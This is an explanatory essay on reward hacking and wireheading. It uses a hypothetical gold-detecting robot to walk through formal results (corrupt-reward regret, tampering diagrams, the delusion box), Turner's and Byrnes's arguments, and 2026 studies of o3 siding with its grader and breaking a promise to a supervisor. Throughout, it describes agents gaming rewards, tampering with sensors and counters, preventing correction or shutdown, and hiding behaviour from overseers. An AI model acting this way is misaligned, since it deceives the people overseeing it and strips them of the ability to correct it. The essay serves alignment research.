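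The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a more basic objection. It argues that reinforcement-learning agents do not, in general, optimise reward. If that is right, an agent could fully understand where its reward comes from and have no interest in getting more. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that adjust the policy directly, without a model that predicts the consequences of actions. The robot in this argument does predict those consequences, so the essay doesn't show that the argument fails for it. Whether training produces such robots is a separate dispute.

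### Corrupt reward as a decision problem

A designer could try to avoid the problem by building a robot that aims to collect gold and treats each reading only as evidence of how much it is collecting. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model for studying how well any such agent could do.

They start from a finite Markov decision process, the formal name for the usual setting of states and actions, and add two functions. The true reward Ṙ(s) is the reward the designer would want the agent to have in state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The corruption function C(s, x) gives the reward that the agent observes in state s if the true reward there is x. The observed reward is therefore

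R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

When the robot holds a piece of pyrite that sets off the detector, the true reward is 0 and the observed reward is 1. These values are reversed when it holds a nugget hidden in clay. In states where the detector is right, C leaves the true reward unchanged. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that discovers its reward sensor short-circuits when it stands in the shower. In the shower, C turns every true reward into 1.

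The model represents a software bug, a sensor error and a deliberate hijacking of the reward in the same way, as a difference between the true reward Ṙ and the observed reward R̂. Results about the model therefore apply both to a robot that gathers pyrite and to one that rewires its detector.

The agent doesn't know which world it is in, only that the world belongs to some class M of possibilities. Everitt and colleagues measure its performance by regret, the amount of true reward it misses compared with the best policy for that world. For a world μ, a policy π, a starting state s₀ and a period of t steps,

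Reg(μ, π, s₀, t) = max over π′ of [G(μ, π′, s₀, t) − G(μ, π, s₀, t)]

where G is the expected total of true reward, without discounting. The worst-case regret Reg(M, π, s₀, t) is the largest regret that the policy has in any world in M.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that M allows every true reward function and every corruption function. The theorem states that for every policy π, starting state s₀ and time t,

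Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ × max over π̌ of Reg(M, π̌, s₀, t)

The right-hand side is half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy. No agent can guarantee a regret below that, however it uses its observations.

The proof pairs each world μ with a mirror world μ⁻, in which every true reward is turned upside down and the corruption function compensates for it:

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

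The observed reward in the mirror world is C⁻(s, 1 − Ṙ(s)) = C(s, Ṙ(s)), the same as in the original. The agent has the same observations in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so if it collects a total true reward of G in the original over t steps, it collects t − G in the mirror world.

Let H be the highest total that any policy could collect in the original world, and L the lowest. The agent's regret there is H − G. In the mirror world, the highest possible total is t − L, so the agent's regret is (t − L) − (t − G) = G − L. The two regrets add up to H − L whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is half of H − L or more. H − L is the largest regret that any policy could have in the original world, so the theorem follows if we take the original world to be the one where H − L is greatest.

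In the gold field, the simplest case has two patches of ground. The detector always responds at the north patch and never at the south patch. This could be because the north patch holds gold and the south patch holds pyrite that doesn't set off the detector. It could also be because the north patch holds pyrite that does set it off, and the south patch holds gold hidden in clay. The robot's readings are identical in both cases. If each step spent on gold is worth one unit of true reward, its regret over 100 steps is:

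| Where the robot digs | Regret if the gold is in the north | Regret if the gold is in the south |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps in the north | 0 | 100 |
| 100 steps in the south | 100 | 0 |
| 50 steps in each | 50 | 50 |

No method of using the readings brings the worst case below 50, and tossing a coin at each step achieves an expected 50 without any detector.

With more patches, the limit is stricter than the theorem's factor of a half. Suppose there are ten patches, the robot can reach any of them in one step, and the detector never responds anywhere. Over 100 steps, the expected number of steps the robot spends on at least one of the patches must be ten or fewer. The class M includes a world in which only that patch has gold, and the robot's regret in that world is at least 90. A robot that picks a patch at random each step has a worst-case regret of exactly 90. In the conference version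 of their work, Everitt and colleagues likewise sum up the theorem by saying that no agent can outperform a random one unless the designer assumes something about the corruption.

### Assumptions that get round the theorem

The theorem concerns the worst case over a very broad class of worlds, including some where the detector responds to everything except gold. Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because allowing every corruption function effectively removes any connection between observed and true reward. Real detectors are rarely that bad. If a robot knows that its detector responds to 98% of nuggets and 30% of pyrite pieces, and that the ground holds equal numbers of each, a response raises the probability of gold from 50% to about 77%. But the designer would have had to measure those rates on lumps whose contents were already known, because field readings alone would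 not have revealed them.

Corrupt states can have a high observed reward and a true reward of zero. When the detector mistakes pyrite for gold, for example, the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Everitt and colleagues therefore reject the assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one. They assume instead that some states are safe, meaning free of corruption, and that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt.

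This limit on corruption is not enough by itself, even in an otherwise easy environment. Everitt and colleagues let the agent move freely and stay in any state, and they make high true rewards common. They prove that, for some classes of worlds, an agent that uses reward only as evidence of true reward can still have an average regret per step that approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. The result requires only that q is at least two and that, once the agent has seen every state, its starting beliefs lead it to prefer one.

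With ten patches, that regret is 0.9 out of a possible 1. Suppose the detector gives a graded reading at each patch, and the robot knows that at most two patches have misleading readings. After visiting all ten, it settles on the patch that seems most likely to be rich. That patch may be nearly worthless, while another with a poor reading is the richest. The robot can't discover this by staying, because it learns about each patch only from readings taken there, and a misleading patch gives the same reading every time.

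Cross-checking removes this difficulty. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward if it can observe the value of each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states, where at most q of the observations can be wrong and a majority vote therefore gives the right answer. Cross-checking requires richer feedback than ordinary reinforcement learning provides, such as a geologist's assessment of a patch after the robot has returned to the laboratory. If cross-checking isn't possible, the designer can assume that good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, which favours an agent that chooses at random among the states with high observed reward.

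Extra evidence is less useful if the robot can influence it. According to *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, when an agent can't influence the process of learning a reward function, that learning resembles Bayesian updating and the agent can't manipulate what it learns. The paper also describes an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. The algorithm is rewarded when the user enters the password correctly, so it has a reason to give the password away. A robot that could sway the geologist's assessment would have a similar reason to do so.

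## From collecting imitations to tampering with the detector

The robot could raise its reward without finding more gold by influencing the geologist's assessment. It could also alter the lump in its gripper, the detector, or the counting program, or influence the people who look after the equipment.

### Where the robot can act

Collecting pyrite takes the least skill, since the robot only has to go where its detector has often gone off. The robot leaves the equipment as the designer built it, and the only failure is that a reading no longer reliably indicates gold.

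The robot could also make its own imitations by rubbing ordinary stones with gold dust. If it can coat and test 20 stones an hour, and the detector responds to 60% of them, it gets 12 positive readings an hour. That is more than it gets from the pyrite bed, and it doesn't need to find any pyrite. The detector and the program still work as built, but the robot has changed the stones so that their surfaces no longer indicate what is inside. To do this, it has to learn a sequence of actions that brings no reward until the last one.

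Testing one real nugget again and again is easier still, because the robot needs only to take it back out of the bin. At one test a minute, the nugget produces nearly 60 readings an hour. All of them are correct, as with the nugget wedged against the window, but the designer wrongly assumed that each reading meant another nugget. *Satisfied, Not Solving* calls this kind of exploit "farming", such as dropping a key and picking it up again because every pick-up brings reward.

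The robot could feed the detector a false signal by pressing an electric coil against the window, making the detector respond as it would to gold. The circuit and the program still work, but there is no lump. A robot has to know what the detector responds to in order to plan this, but one that merely repeats rewarded actions could stumble on it, for instance if its own drill motor happened to set off the detector.

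If the robot alters its reward counter, the detector no longer matters, even if it works perfectly, and the reward is no longer limited to one unit per reading. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent replace all its rewards with the largest number feasible in the program, about 10¹⁶. A robot that digs up one nugget every five steps would need about 5 × 10¹⁶ steps to collect as much reward as that tile gives in one step. To alter its counter, though, the robot must be able to reach the program's memory and change the right number.

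Stopping people from correcting the robot produces no gold readings by itself, but it lets another exploit continue. For example, the nugget wedged against the window gives a return of 10 with γ = 0.9 if nobody interferes. If the designer removes it after five steps and the robot goes back to digging, the return is only about 5.0, so preventing the removal nearly doubles it. If the designer would not come for fifty steps, prevention adds about 0.04. To prevent the removal, the robot has to predict that people will step in, and then keep them away or mislead them. A locked door might keep them out for an afternoon, but *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that an agent could plausibly need control over all existing infrastructure to make wireheading last.

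These options are listed in the order the signal travels, from the ground to the people in charge, but they don't get steadily harder. Hitting an exposed switch on the counter might be easier than coating a stone.

### Paths from action to reward

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw each kind of tampering as a path in a causal influence diagram, a graph of what can affect what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for events, and diamonds for the quantities the agent maximises. A solid arrow means that one thing influences another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so a decision can affect only what lies downstream of it.

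For the gold robot, the path that the designer had in mind is:

action → lump at the window → detector's response → reward

Pyrite produces reward by the same path. Everitt and Hutter call this kind of failure reward gaming, because the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes reward without changing the process. Tampering produces reward by other paths, which they illustrate with an agent that pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The agent's reward goes up by 1 for each diamond there and down by 1 for each rock.

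In reward-function tampering, the agent's action changes the rule that computes reward, which in turn changes the reward. For example, two floor tiles switch the sign of the reward, one for diamonds and one for rocks. With one diamond and three rocks, an agent that avoids the tiles can get a reward of at most 1, while an agent that first steps on the rock tile can push everything into the goal area and get 4. The gold robot tampers in the same way when it rewrites its counting program.

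Feedback tampering can occur only when the agent learns its reward function from people. The agent's action then affects their feedback, which changes the learned reward function and so the reward. In this version of the grid, the user may like or dislike each kind of object, and the agent can ask either an expert, who reports the user's wishes correctly, or a fool, who approves of everything. Suppose likes and dislikes are equally probable and the agent believes whatever it hears. If it asks the expert, it delivers only what the user likes and gets an average reward of 2. If it asks the fool, it delivers all four objects and gets a reward of 4, although their average value to the user is zero. Everitt and Hutter also imagine a robot with a training button on its head that learns to bang its head against a wall.

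In input tampering, the agent's action changes whatever determines the observation, which in turn changes the observation and the reward. The reward function in this grid depends only on a view of the nine tiles around the agent, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that view. The agent uses the same view to find its way, so it does best to memorise the route to the goal area before covering the view up. A shared sensor therefore gives an agent some reason to keep its observations accurate. The gold robot has much less reason, because it finds its way with a camera and gets its reward from a separate detector, so it could ruin the detector and still see where it was going.

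If an event affects the reward only through the robot's own later decisions, the robot gains by influencing it only if doing so provides better information. For example, wiping mud off the camera lens brings reward only if the clearer view leads the robot to choose a better place to dig. Everitt and Hutter count something as a target for tampering only if the agent can influence it and it can affect the reward without going through another of the agent's decisions.

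Even then, the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) write in *Agent Incentives* that a graph "admits" an incentive if at least one set of numbers compatible with the graph produces it. The agent can't gain by controlling an event unless a path leads from its decision through that event to its reward, and even with such a path, whether it gains depends on the numbers. For a robot that can't tell one piece of pyrite from another, the arrows are the same whether the detector's false-positive rate is 30% or 5%, but pyrite is the better choice only at 30%.

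*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives conditions under which tampering always has a higher expected return than acting honestly. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, a tampering action is available in every state and always yields an observed reward of 1, and no honest action has an expected reward above some limit r, which is less than 1. Tampering now then beats any honest action by at least 1 − r, however much the agent values the future. This is because an agent that acts honestly now expects at most r for that step, and afterwards it can at best receive the maximum reward on every step, which an agent that keeps tampering also receives. For the gold robot, r could be 0.98, the chance of a reading when it already has a nugget at the window. The result does not cover a distant switch, because the tampering action is then unavailable in most states.

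An incentive also differs from an intention. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In its simplest form, an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, if a robot that chooses by expected reward stays beside its wedged nugget while the bin remains empty, digging would be just as good if it were guaranteed to bring the same readings, so the robot intended the readings. A guarantee that digging would leave the bin empty wouldn't make it any more attractive, so the empty bin was a side effect. The test depends on what the agent believes, so a robot that didn't know the nugget had slipped against the window would not have intended the readings that followed, even though the path from its action to its reward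 would be the same.

The diagrams also leave out how the robot learned. Everitt and Hutter study incentives because these indicate how an agent would behave as its abilities grew without limit. They note that a real agent's behaviour also depends on its training algorithm, data and random seed. To remove the unwanted paths, they propose changing the agent's objective.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau ask what very capable agents would do if they could always tamper with their inputs. They place the delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The program takes the observation from the world and outputs what the agent observes instead. Initially, the box passes every observation through unchanged.

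A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Ring and Orseau show that the agent will use the box at the latest when

P × 1 > P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r̄). The left side assumes that trying to use the box earns nothing if there isn't one. The right side assumes that an agent that ignores the box gets full reward if there isn't one, which is very generous to honest work. For a robot that digs up one nugget every five steps, r̄ is 0.2 and the threshold is about 56%. If the robot expected to earn 0.2 from digging whether or not the box existed, it would try the box once P was above 20%.

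Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others that have no reward signal. A goal-seeking agent gets a single payoff when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the payoff halves with each step of delay. It uses the box if forging the right observations takes less time than doing the real work. If forging takes three steps and the real work takes ten, a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists is enough. A gold robot whose goal was to see a full bin would therefore be no safer than one that counts readings. A prediction-seeking agent, which tries to predict its next observation, programs the box to show it something monotonous.

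Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many theories of its environment as it can, and it learns nothing about the world beyond the box from observations it wrote itself.

The reinforcement-learning agent needs to falsify only its reward, so it can still observe the world accurately, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and lose that information.

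The setting is highly idealised. The agents are modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, and no computer could run them in full. Ring and Orseau assume that each agent has already explored enough to consider the box likely, that it loses nothing by using the box, and that nothing outside the agent can read its program. The gold robot, by contrast, would have to discover its coil, work out how to use it and give up digging time to do so. Ring and Orseau also offer "statements" with supporting arguments instead of full theorems.

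At first the agents are also immortal, so they risk nothing by ignoring the world. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code either stays the same or becomes that of a "simpleton" agent, which always receives zero reward. An agent with the box receives full reward for as long as its code survives, so its best strategy is to act exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Ring and Orseau expect something similar under other reasonable conditions. This gives the robot a reason to keep people away, even if it has no other interest in them, because a designer could change its code.

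### Which of these is wireheading?

In *Defining AI wireheading*, the AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong tests what counts as wireheading by imagining an AI that controls the weather and gets reward for increasing air pressure. He considers it clear wireheading if the AI rewrites its reward counter, changes the wire into the counter, or threatens the people who decide what goes on the wire. He also counts it as clear wireheading if the AI sets every barometer to read high, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. If the AI instead filled the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the result would be a disaster that nobody wanted, but Armstrong doubts that this is wireheading, because the pressure really has gone up.

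Armstrong's definition depends on scale. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that was supposed to measure the goal and no longer does so afterwards. A barometer, even with its dome, is tiny compared with the atmosphere. Armstrong accepts that this leaves borderline cases, since the domes could grow until they merged into one around the planet. Someone replied that these intermediate cases might never arise, because no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. The definition also depends on what the designer wants. If the designer only wanted to see how many readings the detector could produce before it wore out, holding a nugget to it all day would be the intended behaviour.

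*Defining AI wireheading* also rejects a broader usage that counts any divergence between the true goal and its substitute as wireheading. Under that usage, collecting pyrite would be wireheading, but so would almost every example of Goodhart's law. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses the word much more narrowly, only for tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. The "classical wireheading" of the cleaning robot comes from a reply to that post. The reply groups tampering with the reward signal together with tampering with the reward function and its inputs.

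Applied to the gold robot, these distinctions give:

| What the robot does | Gaming or tampering | Manipulates a narrow measurement channel | Alters the reward signal itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects pyrite | Gaming | No | No |
| Coats stones | Input tampering | Doubtful | No |
| Holds up one nugget repeatedly | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Feeds the detector a false signal | Input tampering | Yes | No |
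| Alters the counter | Reward-function tampering | Yes | Only if it overwrites the number, not the program |
| Stops people from correcting it | Feedback tampering, if their judgements set the reward | Yes, on the same condition | No |

The pyrite case resembles the carbon dioxide case, because the robot fills its bin with the wrong mineral without making the detector less reliable. Coated stones are harder to classify. Everitt and Hutter count it as input tampering if a factory robot sticks coloured tape around the building to make its reward function register that the boxes are in place, and gold dust on a stone has much the same effect on the detector. But the robot has to coat every stone separately, which looks more like making fakes than taking control of a measuring device.

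The repeated nugget could be classed as input tampering or as farming. The wedged nugget counted as input tampering earlier because its readings are false evidence of how much gold the robot has found. *Satisfied, Not Solving* would presumably call the repeated nugget farming, since every reading comes from a real event. Researchers disagree about real machines too. Everitt and Hutter list the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object under input tampering, while *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives it as an example of reward hacking that is not wireheading.

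One reader of *Defining AI wireheading* asked why anyone should separate wireheading from other reward hacking, since the fix is always a reward function that matches the real goal. Another answered that different failures might need different fixes. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* agrees with the second reader, and says that ordinary reward hacking requires a better specification of the reward, while wireheading requires a system in which the agent can't control its reward signal.

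For the gold robot, the second view is more useful. A detector that never responded to pyrite would cut the pyrite bed's yield from 9 readings an hour to zero, but the robot could still use the coil or rewrite the counter. A locked steel case around the counter would protect the program, but pyrite would still yield 9 readings an hour. Neither measure would affect the single nugget, which would still yield nearly 60 readings an hour. To stop that, the designer would have to change what earns reward, perhaps by rewarding the weight of the bin, but then the robot would also earn reward for collecting ordinary stones.

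## Whether a trained robot comes to pursue the reading

Coating stones, testing one nugget over and over, and holding a coil to the detector would all bring the gold robot more reward than digging. But the robot has a reason to do these things only if it pursues reward, and a robot trained with reward may end up pursuing something else. Alex Turner argues for this possibility in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

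### How reward changes a policy

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A gold robot of this kind would prefer a reading with no gold to gold with no reading. Turner doubts that training usually produces such agents, and the argument starts from what an update does. In the simplest methods that adjust the policy directly, each update changes the policy's internal numbers by

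a × G × ∇ log π

π is the probability the policy gave to the action the robot took, and ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes that action more probable. G and a are the return and the step size, as before. Reward affects the update only through G, which determines how far the policy moves. The update strengthens whatever led to the action, perhaps a link from a yellow patch on the camera to digging, but doesn't add any interest in reward.

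In Turner's example of eating pizza with friends, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as the thought that the shop is nearby. It would strengthen the thought "this will be rewarding" only in somebody who was already thinking it. Similarly, a robot that has never touched its detector's wiring has never been rewarded for doing so. Training could make tampering more likely only indirectly, if tampering resembled something the robot had done.

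One objection is that training keeps the policies that score well, so the policies it keeps should be those that pursue the score. Turner replies that evolution selected for the number of offspring, yet people mostly pursue other things. If all the gold in the training valley is yellow, selecting for reward also selects for finding yellow things.

A clever robot might still work out what the wiring does and decide to use it. Turner thinks most goals would give the robot a reason not to. A robot that wants gold, and understands that tampering would train it to tamper again, can predict that it would end up digging less gold, so by its own standards it should leave the wiring alone. This argument works only if the robot acquired a goal such as gold before it learned about the wiring. Turner expects that order, because an agent can learn to put things in a bin long before it can understand its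 own training. Turner doesn't rule out reward optimisers, and accepts that some people seem to value pleasure for its own sake.

### Three robots with the same training record

Suppose that three robots train in the valley without pyrite and earn the same reward there, although one comes to pursue gold, another shiny yellow stones, and another readings. They behave differently only later:

| What the robot pursues | It finds pyrite that sets off the detector | Somebody tells it that the object is pyrite | It can reach the detector's wiring |
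|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Keeps it by mistake | Throws it away | Leaves the wiring alone |
| Shiny yellow stones | Keeps it | Keeps it | Leaves the wiring alone |
| Readings | Keeps it | Keeps it and looks for more | Sets off the detector without a stone |

A robot that collects pyrite could be pursuing gold, yellow stones or readings, because even the robot that wants gold relies on the detector, which pyrite can set off. If the designer tells the robots that a stone is pyrite, and they understand and believe this, only the one that pursues gold would drop the stone. The designer could distinguish the other two by handing them pyrite that doesn't set off the detector. The robot that pursues yellow stones would keep it, and the one that pursues readings would drop it.

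Access to the wiring is a less reliable test of what a robot wants than the table suggests. Quintin Pope remarks in Turner's essay that an agent would probably want control of its reward button just to stop anyone from changing its values. A robot that wants gold might therefore seize the wiring so that nobody could retrain it to collect silver. To tell whether it wanted gold or the reading, the designer would have to watch whether it then went back to digging.

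### What agents in video games learned to pursue

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) produced agents much like the robot that pursues yellow stones. An agent misgeneralises its goal when it keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Such an agent gets less reward in the new setting, whereas a robot at the pyrite bed gets more than before.

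In their best-known experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a game in which it has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In another game, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the experimenters offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. It had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape, just as a gold robot might learn to look for yellow lumps.

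An agent can also learn to pursue a means to a goal for its own sake. In a game where keys open chests and only opening chests earns points, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The researchers suggest that agents tend to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended goal or occur more often.

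Different parts of one agent can learn different substitutes. The CoinRun agent had a policy that chose its moves and a separate network, the critic, that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. When the experimenters let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials, moving away from the positions with the highest values.

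These results support Turner's reply about selection. The reward function was correct in each game, and the agents still learned to pursue things that had only coincided with reward. But the agents had no way to tamper with the reward itself, so the results can't show whether agents with that ability would use it.

More varied training can correct a robot that pursues yellow stones, but it never favours gold over readings. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. The gold robot's designer could similarly scatter some pyrite in the valley. If the detector never responded to pyrite, a robot that pursued yellow stones would waste time on it, and training would correct the robot. But a robot that pursued gold would still earn the same reward as one that pursued readings. With the original detector, which does respond to pyrite, a robot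 that recognised pyrite and refused it would earn less than one that pursued readings.

Training on varied tasks could even favour the pursuit of reward itself. Suppose the robot has to find gold on some days, find coal on others, and map tunnels on the rest, and success at any of these tasks raises the same counter. An interest in raising the counter would then help with every task, unlike an interest in yellow lumps, which would help only with finding gold. Turner accepts that broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward in this way, but points out that it also selects for doing each of the tasks.

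### Coming across the shortcut by accident

A robot can learn to tamper without wanting readings. Once it had tried setting off the detector through the wiring, the simple rule that led it to the pyrite bed would also lead it to do this again. Suppose this takes eight particular moves in a row, and a robot exploring at random has ten moves to choose from at each step. On average, it would get the sequence right once in 100 million attempts, which would take about 190 years at one attempt a minute. A simulated robot could make that many attempts much sooner, but it could find the sequence only if the simulation included the wiring.

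Sometimes the shortcut is much easier to reach. In one case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a language model's reward is the grade it gives itself, so it can raise its reward just by writing a higher number.

Some learning methods are proven to eventually find the policy with the highest return. That policy would include tampering with the detector if tampering yields the most reward. Turner objects that the conditions of these proofs don't hold in the real world. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, and people don't have to try every drug, however rewarding it might be.

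*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018), an early analysis of how such learning can go wrong, also drew on drugs, starting from the neuroscientist David Redish's model of cocaine addiction. It studied Q-learning, which keeps estimates like the robot's but also counts expected future reward. Normally, learning stops when the estimate matches the reward. In Redish's model, the drug keeps the difference between reward and estimate positive, whatever the estimate is. If something kept that difference at 1 or more for the gold robot, its estimate would grow by at least 0.2 every hour, without limit.

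Behzadan and colleagues tested a simpler kind of drug in the game of Snake, where a snake grows by one square for each seed it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a drug that brings k times the reward of a seed but makes the snake u squares longer. They called the agent addicted if it took the drug even though the seed led to a more valuable position. On an n × n board with a snake of initial length L₀, they derived these conditions:

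(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀ and k/u < 1

The left-hand condition makes the drug's extra reward greater than everything the agent could still earn from seeds. The right-hand condition makes the drug worse in the long run, because the drug uses up more space than seeds do for each unit of reward.

The experiments barely tested this analysis. With an 8 × 8 board, an initial length of 4 and γ = 0.9, the drug would have to be worth more than 55 seeds. It would then also have to lengthen the snake by more than 55 squares, on a board with 60 free. The strongest drug tested had k = 6, which makes the left-hand side 5.6 when it needs to be more than 60, although Behzadan and colleagues present this drug as meeting both conditions. Agents trained with drugs scored lower than those trained without them, and ate slightly but not significantly more drugs than seeds. The drug was also an ordinary item in the game,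 so the agents weren't tampering with anything. The study is more useful as an early example of how a large immediate reward can draw an agent away from a better long-term result.

Whether the gold robot comes to pursue the reading depends largely on whether it keeps learning after training. If its policy is fixed when it leaves the valley, setting off the detector by accident has no lasting effect. If it is still learning with a step size of 0.2, a single hour with 60 readings raises its estimate for the wiring from 0 to 12, four times its estimate for the seam. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

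### Planning a shortcut without trying it

A model-based robot can predict the effect of tampering without having tried it, so the limits of random exploration offer less protection. Turner's essay is mainly about model-free methods, but he grants that AIXI, the idealised agent Ring and Orseau used, would seize its reward. He suggests that the outcome for real systems probably depends on how much of their computation goes into search while they run.

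Whether the robot comes to pursue the reading also depends on how its planner scores plans. If the designer builds the counting program into the planner, the robot will look for whatever makes the counter go up, and plans that use the coil will score very well. Many designs instead use a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow. Suppose the detector has a lamp that lights up with each reading, and that in training the lamp never lit up without a yellow lump in the gripper. The value function would fit the training record equally well if it gave all the credit for a reading to the lump, all of it to the lamp, or a share w to the lamp and 1 − w to the lump.

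An hour at the seam that yields three nuggets then has a value of 3 for any w. An hour of using the coil to light the lamp once a minute has a value of 60w. The robot prefers the coil if w is above 0.05, so a little credit to the lamp is enough. If w were 0, the robot would still dig for gold, even though it understood what the coil does.

This gap between reward and learned value is central to the AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes's argument about future agents. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brains' reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but they reject it before trying it because of their learned values. Some people with alcoholism even take disulfiram, which Byrnes describes as editing their own reward function to agree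 with their values.

Turner uses the same behaviour as a reason to expect little wireheading. Byrnes considers it from the perspective of the programmer, who would find that the agent had rejected the reward function they wrote. Either way, the designer can't infer the robot's goal from the detector.

Byrnes was responding to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, who expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience. They suggest that an agent asked to improve somebody's fitness could get reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and that user feedback could correct the reward over time. Byrnes replies that the agent could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker. The shaker would do to the tracker what the coil does to the gold detector.

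Programmers usually deal with such tricks by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle. Such an agent could hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it.

Byrnes doesn't find the good behaviour of current language models very reassuring. They learn by imitating human text before they receive any reward, whereas an agent trained by experience can learn what people do without wanting to do the same. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that these failures will return because reward functions for such agents will be written in code rather than natural language.

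Byrnes is also more willing than Turner to say that an agent will want the reward itself. *Reward button alignment* argues that a few presses of a reward button will generally make a model-based agent want more, as a few doses of a drug would. *Self-dialogue* compares the agent to somebody who gets cookies from a machine for thinking about wispy clouds, but would take the cookies directly if the machine were easy to break into. An imaginary optimist in that dialogue objects that language models trained on human feedback don't seem to behave this way. The pessimist disputes the evidence but concedes that the case is less clear for language models.

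The argument shows convincingly that a planner could find the coil without any practice. It is weaker on how likely a planner is to want to use the coil, because the agents Byrnes has in mind don't exist yet and Byrnes acknowledges that the clearest examples of the gap between reward and value come from people.

### Agents that know about their graders

Turner's original argument relied partly on agents having no thoughts about reward early in training, so that there would be no such thoughts for the reward to strengthen. In a 2025 note, Turner accepts that language models are different, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

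In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of o3, a model that reasons in text before answering, saved at different points in reinforcement learning. This training was meant to make the model more capable and came before any safety training. As it continued, the model wrote more about how something outside the scenario might check or score its work. Longer reasoning didn't explain the increase, which also occurred in a test where the length stayed about the same. The model also searched its files for a grader more often. Successful reward hacking nevertheless remained very rare in the training tasks.

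Written reasoning is hard to interpret. The post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show what Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they show. A model that mentions its grader in its reasoning might have behaved the same way without that thought.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing what a model believed about its grader and observing its behavior. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style of code while users prefer the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is responding to beliefs about what earns reward. The documents had to say that the grader and users wanted different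 things, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. A comparable test for the gold robot would be to teach it that the detector now responds to quartz while the designer still wants gold, and then see what it brings back.

Across four checkpoints of the o3 run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

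The same method gave a higher score to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points for the version trained to cheat.

The method isn't fully reliable. Højmark and colleagues checked it on models they had trained to please a known party. The model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks.

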